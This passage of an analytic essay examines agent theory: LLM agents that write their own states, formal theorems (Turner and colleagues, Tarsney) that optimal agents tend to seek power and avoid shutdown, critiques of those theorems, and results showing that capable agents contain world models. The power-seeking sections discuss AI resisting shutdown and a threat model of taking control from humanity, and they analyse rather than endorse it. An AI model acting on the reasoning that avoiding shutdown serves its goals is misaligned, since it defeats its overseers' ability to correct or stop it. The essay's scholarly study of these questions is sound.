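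Dong and colleagues claim that their agent achieves some level of competence in any environment, but their bound is finite only if the averaging time τ is finite. Suppose the robot could drop the key into a canal. Once the key is in the canal, every policy earns nothing, so any policy that earns something from the start has an infinite averaging time. This holds even if the policy never goes near the canal, because the definition covers all histories. The theorem doesn't assume that the environment is finite or fully observed, but it still needs a version of the assumption that agents can recover from mistakes.

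### States that the agent writes for itself

The designer of the three-search robot chose what it remembers. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) leave this choice to a language model, which writes its own states as it works. They consider agents that use web browsers and computer terminals, which return text with no list of states. They argue that no single map from histories to states would suit all of an agent's goals, because details that are irrelevant to summarising a web page may be essential to buying something there.

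The agent first writes a chain of checkable statements leading from its present situation to its goal. For the robot, these might be "drawer 17 is open" and "the robot is holding the key". The agent then picks an action that should make the next statement true and checks the result against the plan. One action may satisfy several statements at once. Statements that pass become states, and the agent moves on to the next statement. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and after a set number of failures it rewrites the rest of the plan.

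Jeong and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks and compared it with other methods that do not train the language model further.

| Test | Measure | State-Centric Decision Process | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | Plans that meet every requirement | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| AssistantBench (questions that need web research) | Accuracy | 31.8% | 28.3% |
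| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Average score out of 100 | 59.2 | 47.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | Exactly right answers | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue (questions with longer chains of facts) | Exactly right answers | 41.4% | 34.2% |

In ScienceWorld, the agent led the next best method by about 2 points on short tasks and 16 on long ones, as we would expect if the states help it keep track of its progress. When the researchers accepted every statement without checking it, the score fell from 59.2 to 15.7. The lower score is partly an estimate, because the researchers rescaled it using factors taken from the agent's recorded runs.

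Some of the other comparisons are less fair. The trip planner chose only from options that already met the budget and other requirements, which removes much of the difficulty. The next best method on MuSiQue used GPT-3, a much older model than the new method's GPT-4o. On the hardest questions in AssistantBench, another system scored slightly higher, with 16.9% against 16.0%. All the models in these tests are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may need less help keeping track of their progress.

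The test results do not show that the statements have the Markov property. Jeong and colleagues offer a proof that the latest state and the remaining plan together have this property. But the proof assumes that the environment's response depends on earlier events only through these two things, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. They call the assumption mild, but it fails in the flat. Suppose the robot's latest state is "the robot is at the drawers" and the next statement in its plan is "the robot has found the key". Twelve failed searches change neither, but they make the next search more likely to succeed.

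A false statement can also pass the check. When the agent certified that it had reached its goal, its final answer was right 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. The agent plans its next step as if each certified statement were true, whereas an agent with a belief state would keep track of how uncertain the statement is. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the certified states could be used to train better agents with methods designed for MDPs, but they have not tried this.

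## Power-seeking theorems and when results from small models carry over

The choice of states can affect what a theorem predicts about an agent, as well as how well the agent learns. The clearest case is a group of results about power. Several researchers have argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, since it can do little for its goal after a shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of this argument into theorems about finite, fully observed MDPs. Roughly, if one action keeps open a copy of every option that another action does, and more besides, then most reward functions favour the first action.

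### What "options", "most" and "power" mean

Turner and colleagues fix the states and transitions of an MDP and let the reward function vary. The reward R(s) depends only on the state. If the agent starts in some state and follows a policy, its visit distribution f lists how often it expects to be in each state s, with later visits shrunk by the discount factor:

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The value of the policy is then the sum of f(s) × R(s) over all states. The agent's options are the visit distributions it can produce from its present state. A set of options A contains a copy of a set B if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A.

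"Most" refers to rearrangements of a reward function, which are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. Action a beats action a′ for most reward functions if every reward function has at least as many rearrangements that make a optimal but not a′ as rearrangements that make a′ optimal but not a. The two counts can be equal, so "most" can mean exactly half.

The power of a state is the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, where the average runs over some distribution of reward functions:

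POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If the options after action a contain a copy of the options after a′, and the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions, then a is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which compares only the states and cycles where the agent can end up. If there are several states where such an agent could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one. Being switched off is a state the agent can't leave, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.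 A robot may still pause in the middle of a room, because it can leave again.

### One off switch and three rooms

A robot can switch itself off, or it can go down a corridor and stay permanently in the kitchen, the bedroom or the study. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the four possible end states matter. If their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going down the corridor is best with probability 3/4. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is close to 1, the robot's POWER is 3/4 in the corridor and 1/2 when it is off. These results depend on the robot valuing long-run rewards. If it cared only about its next reward, it would compare being off with being in the corridor, and each would be better half the time.

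The theorem also applies when we know the rewards. If they are 10, 6, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four ends. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18.

The proof pairs each rearrangement in which switching off is the only best choice with one in which carrying on is best. It does this by swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen, which gives the kitchen the highest reward. Repeating the swap restores the original, so no two rearrangements share a partner. At least as many rearrangements therefore favour carrying on as favour switching off. The general proof uses the same argument with the swap that copies one set of options into the other.

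### Splitting the off state

Now suppose the robot can choose which of nine digits its display shows after it switches off, and that rewards can vary as much between digits as between rooms. There are now 12 possible ends, only three of which are rooms, so the probability that carrying on is best falls to 1/4. The swap argument now implies that switching off is more likely to be best, although the robot has gained only a choice of digit on its display.

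The effect of a split depends on what the robot controls and what its rewards distinguish. The probabilities below are for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| After the robot switches off | Probability that carrying on is best |
|---|---|
| One off state | 3/4 |
| Nine off states, and the robot chooses one | 1/4 |
| Nine off states, and chance picks one | 31/36, or 86% |
| Nine off states that always have equal rewards | 3/4 |

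When the digit is random, the robot's expected reward is the average of nine rewards, which is rarely higher than the reward for the best of three rooms. So pointing out that a switched-off robot has countless arrangements of molecules is not enough, because the robot cannot choose among them and few reward functions that anyone would write would give them different rewards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns the split into a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If defenders accept this, designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and filling it with harmless activities such as counting sheep. Defenders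 could instead reply that an intelligent agent would notice how similar these states are and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

Turner accepts that if a reward function could distinguish a vast number of ways to lose a video game, optimal policies would tend to lose immediately. But a Dreamland would not attract a robot rewarded only for fetching keys, because every state there would have a reward of zero. For the same reason, the number of rooms in the flat gives this robot no motive to stay switched on. Dreamland is unconvincing as a safety measure, but it is good evidence that counting states does not predict what an agent with a particular goal will do.

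### When the states form a tree

The tendency disappears if the state is described so that it includes a log of every action the robot has chosen, even if nobody reads the log. Different sequences of actions then lead to different states, so the states form a tree. If the robot has the same number of choices at every step, all the branches have the same shape, and swapping the rewards on two branches turns any reward function that favours either branch into one that favours the other. With two actions and ten steps, for example, each first action leads to 512 of the 1,024 end states. Each first action is therefore best for equally many rearrangements of a reward function, even if one of them wrecks the robot. Using the whole history as the state produces a similar tree.

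Turner agrees that the tendency disappears in this tree, but points out that this requires the log to keep recording the robot's choices after the robot is off. A security camera could not do that, because a robot that is off makes no choices to record. With a camera, the branch where the robot is off stops dividing, so the usual argument applies.

Adding the log also changes which goals we are counting. Among reward functions that ignore the log, the share that favour carrying on is the same as before. But these are a tiny minority of the reward functions on the tree, where any sequence of actions, however pointless, is best for some reward function. Turner expects the goals that people actually give to agents to have more structure than this, and so expects the tendency to appear in practice. This is plausible but does not follow from the theorem. The definition of POWER allows us to give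 simple reward functions more weight, but the theorem compares a distribution with its own rearrangements. It implies nothing about the original distribution unless rearranging the states leaves that distribution unchanged.

### Is the encoding a fact about the agent?

The critics conclude that power-seeking depends on how a modeller chooses to draw the states. Turner once agreed, but now gives the same reply as for the ghost in the video game, that the agent's interface with its environment settles how to draw them. If the next input depends only on the present input and action, the interface and the behaviour of the world together determine the MDP. We can then check whether the off state is one state or nine by finding out whether the policy's inputs and the reward function distinguish nine cases. By this test, the ghost is not a huge number of different end states.

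One critic replied that this only moves the arbitrary choice from the states to the interface. Turner answered that the agent's designers make that choice, and that anyone predicting the agent's behaviour should treat it as a fact about the agent. This seems right for an agent that already exists, but it helps less in predicting agents that nobody has built, because we would need to know their interfaces and show that reasonable alternatives lead to the same conclusion. Turner thinks such alternatives probably would, but does not claim to have shown it.

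The reply is also weaker when part of the state is hidden. Turner thinks that the same point holds for POMDPs, but an interface fixes only what the agent sees and does. Two POMDPs with different numbers of hidden states can produce the same observations. If a goal concerns the hidden states, as "find the key" does, the interface does not determine how many states to count.

### Removing the assumption of an MDP

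Hidden state can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose the three rooms are behind identical doors in a random order, and the robot cannot leave the room it enters. Of the four possible ends (the three rooms and being off), three have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of 0, so there are four arrangements. If being off has the 0, carrying on is better. In the other three arrangements, switching off is better, because it is certain to give 1 while a random room gives 2/3 on average. If the doors were labelled, switching off would never be strictly better, because the robot could always choose a room with a reward of 1.

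Counting states causes the problem. A robot that cannot tell the doors apart chooses between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and continuing gives it only one lottery. Later theorems compare lotteries or outcomes directly, so they do not need a finite MDP.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It describes an agent by a rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some swap turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n different swaps do this and always produce different settings, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. For the robot with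 labelled doors, A is being off, B is the three rooms and n is 3, which gives the 18 to 6 found earlier.

Many ways of making decisions satisfy the condition, including a learner that tries five actions at random intervals, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best. A rule that always picks the same action does not satisfy it, and neither does a learner too weak to find the outcomes in B. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the last case with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning program for Atari games, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to other rooms. A program that can explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping their values makes it leave to fetch the sword.

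From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget and so more inclined to seek power. But the strength of the tendency depends on how we describe goals. If any screen can have any reward, the guaranteed ratio is about the number of final screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that do not, which is very large. If rewards depend only on the values of four kinds of item, swapping the key and sword guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour leaving as favour staying. The split-state problem therefore also arises outside MDPs. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they acknowledge that they do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

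### Options that include other options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a power-seeking theorem with weaker assumptions about goals and environments. His agents face finite decision trees of choices and chance events, and they maximise the expected utility of the final outcome. He picks the utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities and almost never gives every outcome the same utility. We can write any POMDP with known rules and a fixed number of steps as such a tree, with observations as chance events, so his results also apply when some of the state is hidden from the agent.

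Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that two choices make available.

| How the larger set relates to the smaller | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It contains every lottery in the smaller set, and more | More likely to choose the larger set |
| It extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | Almost certain to choose the larger set |
| It contains a copy of the smaller set after relabelling outcomes, and more | At least as likely to choose the larger set |

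The relabelled case is closest to the theorem of Turner and colleagues and has the weakest conclusion. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is a relabelled copy of the upper lottery, with the first two outcomes swapped, so going down gives the agent strictly more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so agents are no more likely to go down than up, despite the extra option.

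True inclusion gives a stronger conclusion and avoids much of the problem with split states. Suppose the robot with nine digits can carry on and still switch itself off later, with any digit. It can then reach all 12 ends by carrying on, but only nine by switching off now. If delay does not matter, carrying on is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever a room has the highest reward. This holds however many states the off state is split into. The log of actions would still cause difficulty, because switching off now and switching off later leave different logs.

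This part of the power-seeking argument holds up best without MDPs, but it applies to few real decisions. Tarsney admits that nearly every choice closes off some possibilities that another would leave open, so neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's. He also proves that no general measure of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about its goals. He expects the results to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

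### Criticisms that do not depend on the model

Thorstad has two further objections that a better model of the environment would not resolve. The first is that the theorem concerns the wrong step in the argument for catastrophe. It suggests that an agent will resist shutdown if shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goals, but not that those goals will require taking control from humanity. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save whales. For the second, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

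Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was never close to having these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make this person more likely to commit a crime. He argues that an intelligent agent with reasonable training would likewise have been unlikely to acquire most rearrangements of its values.

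Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem can't establish how hard, because it doesn't model training. I think evidence about what training produces would be more informative here than a theorem about a richer class of environments.

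### Which results carry over

Every MDP is a POMDP in which the observation is the state itself. Whether a result about MDPs extends to POMDPs, or to any other wider class, depends on the kind of result.

| Result for finite MDPs | In a wider class | In a narrower class |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee for every MDP | May fail, so it needs a new proof | Holds |
| A counterexample | Holds | Holds only if the class contains the example |
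| A lower bound for every algorithm | Holds | May fail |
| A claim about most reward functions | Depends on what we count | Depends on what we count |

For example, an optimal agent does not always prefer the action that leads to more power. Suppose a robot in a lobby can go to a café or straight to a corridor with two offices. It can stay in the café for ever or walk on to the corridor, so the café gives it three places where it can end up permanently, while the corridor gives it only the two offices. With evenly spread rewards and γ close to 1, its POWER is 3/4 in the café and 2/3 in the corridor. But going to the café is best only when the café has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise an office is best, and the robot gets there sooner by going straight to the corridor. Turner and colleagues give a small MDP with the same numbers. Since POMDPs and computable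 environments both include this MDP, the claim that optimal agents always prefer more power is false for those classes too.

The lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, which grows with √(DSAT), also applies to POMDPs with S hidden states, because every MDP is also a POMDP and an algorithm that did better in every such POMDP would do better in every MDP too. Their upper bound, for the UCRL2 algorithm, does not extend to POMDPs. Suppose the safe that gives no hints has a secret sequence of 100 presses instead of 40. It then has about 200 states and a diameter of at most 200, and the best policy earns 0.01 per press. If the upper bound covered POMDPs, an agent using UCRL2 would have a 90% chance of averaging more than half of this over the first 10¹⁹ presses. But any agent that doesn't know the sequence in advance has less than a one in a trillion chance of opening the safe even once in that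 many presses.

The everyday world may contain nothing like the hardest finite MDPs, so it is not obviously a wider class than finite MDPs. A counterexample in an MDP therefore refutes a claim about all environments, but it doesn't show that the claim fails in everyday environments.

When a guarantee does not extend automatically to a broader setting, its proof usually shows what would have to change. The analysis of UCRL2 relies on the agent recognising a state when it returns to it, which it cannot do when the state is hidden. The swap argument about power needs only outcomes, their values and a way to exchange them, so later researchers could extend it beyond MDPs. The theorem about reconstructing an environment from an agent's choices needed a new proof when Cifuentes dropped the assumption that the agent observes the full state.

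### The case for starting small

Turner concedes that MDPs are unrealistic but defends starting with them. Turner thinks that starting with more complex environments would have meant much more work on the theorems for little benefit, and that MDPs made the central idea easier to reach. Later work supports this choice. The swap argument is easy to see with four end states, and Turner and Tadepalli kept it when they stopped assuming MDPs and optimal agents.

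Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar case for learning theory. Finite MDPs are a good warm-up because regret bounds are easier to prove for them, and some of the algorithms and proof techniques also work for MDPs with a continuum of states. Kosoy adds that environments in which the agent can recover from every action are a sanity test for any proposed general learning algorithm. Something is wrong with an algorithm that fails this test, though passing it does not show that the algorithm is good enough for the real world.

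This test is sound for an algorithm meant to work in every environment, since a guarantee for a wide class of environments must hold in each one. An algorithm meant only for everyday problems could reasonably fail in one of the contrived MDPs of Jaksch and colleagues, but failing to learn which of three levers gives the most seeds would still count against it, because that problem is not contrived.

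Starting with small models can also hide what a theorem depends on, as the example of the identical doors shows. When the robot can see where each door leads, counting rooms and counting lotteries give the same answer, so someone who works only with MDPs has no reason to notice that the theorem depends on lotteries.

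## Theorems that say capable agents contain world models

Some theorems infer what an agent must know from how well it performs, whereas Turner and colleagues predict what an agent will do from what it wants. A robot that can fetch anything in the flat, tidy up and get back to its charger seems to need some knowledge of how the flat works. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can react to what it sees without storing a description of the world.

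In 1970 Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy. They count that policy as a model of the environment, and people often summarise their result, the good regulator theorem, as the claim that anything good at controlling a system must be a model of that system. That claim seems to contradict Brooks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby proved much less. A robot that does the same thing in every state also has a deterministic policy, and nobody could use that policy to predict the environment.

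Richens and colleagues prove that, if an agent is capable enough and its environment simple enough, anyone who can see the agent's choices can use them to estimate every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), with a known limit on the error. They call this estimate a world model.

### Betting on a drawer

The environment is a finite, communicating MDP with at least two actions and no rewards. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state.

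The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a given set of states, or of states and actions, now, at the next step or at some later time. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals, and some goals let the agent choose between several sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

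The agent's policy deterministically maps the history and the goal to one action. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent reaches a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 20% must reach it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose the flat has glass-fronted drawers, so the robot can see everything, and drawer 3 opens on 90% of pulls. We can find this number by offering the robot a bet. The robot first makes a low or high beep, then pulls drawer 3 fifty times, returning the flat to the same starting state before each pull. It succeeds if the drawer opens at most k times after a low beep, or more than k times after a high beep.

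For small k, the high beep is the better bet. It wins 62% of the time at k = 44 but only 43% at k = 45. A perfect robot therefore switches to the low beep at k = 45, and 45/50 is 0.9. We only have to look at the robot's first action for each k from 0 to 50, so it never has to pull the drawer.

A robot with a failure rate of 20% gives the same answer. Betting on the low beep wins 57% of the time at k = 45, so the robot must win at least 80% as often, or 46% of the time. Betting on the high beep would fall short of that. Such a robot can bet wrongly only when the two beeps have similar chances of winning.

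The argument depends on the assumptions about the environment. The robot can always restore the starting state because the environment is communicating, and the robot knows when it has done so because it sees the state. All fifty pulls have the same odds because the transition probabilities are fixed.

In general, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

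A bet on N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, so fifty pulls correspond to n = 101. For an agent that never fails, meaning δ = 0, the bound gives these errors:

| True probability | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |

At depth 101, the bound allows an error larger than 0.01 for an event with a probability of 0.01, so the recovered model may leave the event out. The bound is loose for perfect agents. Their choices switch at a number within one of the average number of successes, so fifty attempts are enough to recover every probability to within 0.02. For poor agents, greater depth makes up for a high failure rate, so an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at depth 1,001 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 101.

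### What the agent has to know

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model of its environment, even if its designers never intended it to. The model's information is in the agent's policy, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. To have drawer 3 open at the next step, the robot only has to know that pulling it is more likely to work than any other action, so it makes the same choice whether pulling works 90% or 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind give no bound on any single transition probability. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task takes several coordinated steps.

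The recovered model also leaves out some things that people know about their surroundings. Suppose drawer 3 opens on 90% of gentle pulls and 50% of hard ones. These two numbers do not determine whether a gentle pull that has just failed would have worked if the robot had pulled harder. Nayebi proves that even a perfect record on the bets does not, in general, determine the answers to such questions.

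Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate, but they were still accurate on average. The models' average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 4%.

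This is good evidence that the theorem assumes more competence than the method needs, at least in a small world with nothing hidden. Nayebi has since proved a bound that assumes only a low average failure rate and allows the agent to act at random, but greater depth can no longer reduce the guaranteed error below that rate. An agent with an average failure rate of 4% might be right about nearly all transitions and badly wrong about the rest, and longer bets would not change that.

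General agents may not need to be good at these bets at all. The bets are close to direct questions about transition probabilities, so an agent that answers them well obviously knows the probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider this class of goals unnatural. A robot could be very good at fetching keys without knowing whether drawer 3 is more likely to open 44 or 45 times in 50 pulls. The theorem is convincing about an agent that can achieve any goal we might describe, which is a much stronger requirement than being useful in many situations.

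Richens and colleagues also say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be as flexible in a partly observed environment.

### A robot in the dark

Cifuentes extends the theorem in two steps, first to agents that act at random and then to hidden state. Random choices cause trouble because a robot that tosses a coin before each bet wins half the time whatever k is. Its failure rate is never more than 50%, but its choices reveal nothing about the drawer. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate δ below one half. With N attempts, the error is then at most

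√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For a perfect agent and fifty attempts, this is 0.11 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.046 when it is 0.01. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

The same bound holds when part of the state is hidden, and even when all states look alike. If the robot's camera fails and every picture is black, the robot can still accept the bet about drawer 3. After its first beep it moves at random, and because the environment is finite and communicating, it will eventually pull drawer 3 from the right starting state fifty times. It can't tell when it has done this, but it doesn't need to, because the goal refers to the real state of the flat.

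Moving at random is also the best the robot can do. Each of the fifty pulls has the same probability of opening the drawer, however the robot came to make it, so perfect sight would not improve its chance of winning. Knowledge helps the robot only in choosing the first beep, and that choice reveals the probability just as it did when the robot could see.

It is essential that the bet has no time limit. For example, a robot might try to open or shut one drawer in a chest of 40 at each step, succeeding equally often in both directions. If it picks drawers at random, it returns to any given arrangement of open and shut drawers once every 1.1 trillion steps on average, and then picks the required drawer only one time in 40. At one step per second, fifty such attempts take about 70 million years. A robot that can see the drawers needs about two minutes. Cifuentes notes that the theorem could become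 false if delay reduced the value of success.

It is also hard to see how an agent could learn to satisfy the theorem's assumption in the dark. If every picture is black, a robot has the same experiences in a flat where drawer 3 opens on 90% of pulls as in one where it opens on 10%. It therefore bets the same way in both, and at k = 25 it must lose at least half the time in one of them. The theorem is still correct, but this robot could have a low failure rate only by luck or because somebody had built the right probability into it.

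Cifuentes suggests stating the goals in terms of observations instead, so that the agent can tell when it has succeeded. The theorem then fails, because if every picture is black, every policy produces the same sequence of pictures, and an agent can be perfect without knowing anything about the flat. Nobody has yet worked out which transition probabilities we could recover in less extreme cases.

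### Predicting what the agent will see

No method could recover all of a partly hidden environment's transition probabilities from an agent's behavior. Suppose a lamp sealed inside a wall switches on and off at random and affects nothing else. Its transition probabilities are part of the environment, but an agent that can see only the room has no use for them. Nayebi explains that when several hidden states fit the agent's observations, the agent's chance of winning a bet is an average over those states, and different hidden rules can give the same averages for every goal of limited depth.

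Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must remember, and uses bets about future observations. Suppose the robot's flatmate is equally likely to put the key in drawer 1 or drawer 2, and the robot sees which one. The drawers are cluttered, so searching the correct drawer finds the key 80% of the time. The robot must then bet on whether searching drawer 1 will find the key.

If the robot has forgotten which drawer it was, it has to bet the same way in both cases, and its best plan is always to bet that the search will fail. This is the right bet when the key is in drawer 2. When the key is in drawer 1, the robot wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, so it loses three quarters of its possible success. Its failure rate across the two cases averages 37.5%, and any robot with a lower average must remember something about where the key went. Nayebi's general bounds follow from the same kind of argument.

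Kaelbling and colleagues explained that a belief state is enough for acting well, but they did not show that an agent needs one. Nayebi's result partly shows this. An agent with low average regret on these bets must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions, even if it has no concept of probability. This holds only for predictions that the bets test, so the robot doesn't need to remember where the key is if no bet depends on it.

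Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover more than this by assuming that the environment keeps returning to its start, as a game does. Testing a prediction many times requires returning to the same belief many times, and a robot that has found the key can return to its earlier belief only if the flatmate hides the key again. They show that, with such resets, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

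The same history may take a very long time to occur again. In the tiger problem, 210 different series of ten sounds have six on the left and four on the right, and all of them lead to the same belief, so waiting for any of them is much faster than waiting for one in particular. Goyal and Yadav also accept any history that leads to nearly the right belief, which adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of repetitions exponentially.

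Their conclusion is closer to what an everyday agent could learn than Cifuentes's is, because it concerns what the agent sees. But it relies on resets instead of assuming that the agent can return to earlier states, and everyday life seldom provides resets. They suit a robot that trains in a simulator better than one that lives with a flatmate, who remembers what happened the day before.

### An agent with a single goal

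Harwood and colleagues avoid the bets by considering an agent that is perfect at only one task. The environment has n states and m actions, the agent sees the state, and its reward varies with the state. The agent has no memory and does not act at random, so it always picks the same one of the m actions in a given state, and there are mⁿ possible policies. Before seeing the policy, we regard every table of transition probabilities as equally plausible.

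They prove that each policy is the only best one in an equal share of the possible environments. For the proof, take two policies and an environment in which the first is best. Wherever the two policies choose different actions, swap the consequences of those actions. The second policy now has exactly the effects that the first one had, so it is the best policy in the new environment. The swap matches every environment that favours the first policy with one that favours the second, so the two shares are equal. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which gives

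n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. No policy of this kind could carry more, because there are only mⁿ of them.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this is 46 bits. The transition table has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits leave nearly all of it undetermined. A perfect agent with one goal must know something about its world, but far less than an agent that can win every bet.

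For the flat with 40 drawers and 40 actions, the formula gives about 29 terabytes. This figure is misleading because it is based on the assumption that the robot's best action in one state is no guide to its best action in any other. We know in advance that all the drawers work in the same way, and a good policy for finding the key fits into one sentence. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to some other starting assumptions, but only ones that treat the actions in each state as interchangeable. They leave agents with memory and environments with hidden state to future work.

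### When the model is a table

The model that Richens and colleagues recover is also a table, with an entry for every pair of states and every action. For the flat, the table has about 8 × 10²⁸ entries. Making 51 bets for each entry, at a billion bets per second, would take about 125 trillion years. The theorem still holds for the flat, but nobody could use the method to recover the world model of a robot there.

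A large number of states can also make the table useless even if every entry is accurate. Suppose 40 lamps each turn on or off at random at every step. Each of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns then has a probability of about 10⁻¹². With bets on fifty attempts, a perfect agent's choices give an estimate of zero for every pattern. Each entry is off by less than a trillionth, yet the table implies that none of the patterns can occur.

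A factored description solves both problems if we already know which variables affect which. Subgoals can refer to sets of states, so we can ask about a single drawer and ignore the others. The same proof works, provided each drawer's next position depends only on the action and the variables we hold fixed. With 40 actions and 40 yes-or-no variables, each depending on three variables, there are 12,800 probabilities to find, and about 650,000 bets are enough. The original theorem does not specify which variables to use or imply that the agent uses the same ones.

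The number of goals is a separate problem. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that is competent at every goal up to a given depth, and Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even with two states and two actions, there are 110,592 possible sequences of three subgoals. A goal can include any collection of these sequences as alternatives, so the number of goals has about 33,000 digits.

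The proof uses only a small fraction of these goals. But each bet on fifty pulls must still list every order in which the drawer could open and stick, which makes about 10¹⁵ sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for agents that do not act at random in environments they fully observe. For example, the robot wins if it gives a low beep and drawer 3 sticks on the first pull, or if it gives a high beep and the drawer opens on each of the first s pulls. The low beep wins 10% of the time. The high beep wins 10.9% of the time at s = 21 and 9.8% at s = 22, so a perfect robot switches from the high beep to the low beep at s = 22. This one switch shows that the drawer sticks on between 9.9% and 10.3% of pulls.

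With more bets of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. But some of the bets are almost impossible to win. If the drawer opens half the time, the robot may have to choose between fifty successes in a row and fifty failures in a row, each of which happens about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Richens and colleagues see being able to measure an agent's competence as an advantage of their approach. In their bets the better side always wins at least half the time, so we can check an agent's record, which nobody could do for bets on fifty successes in a row.

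### From information to structure

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies equally to a robot that understands drawers and to a very large table that lists the right beep for every bet. The theorem is about what can be inferred from an agent's choices, whereas Brooks and his opponents disagreed about what happens inside the agent.

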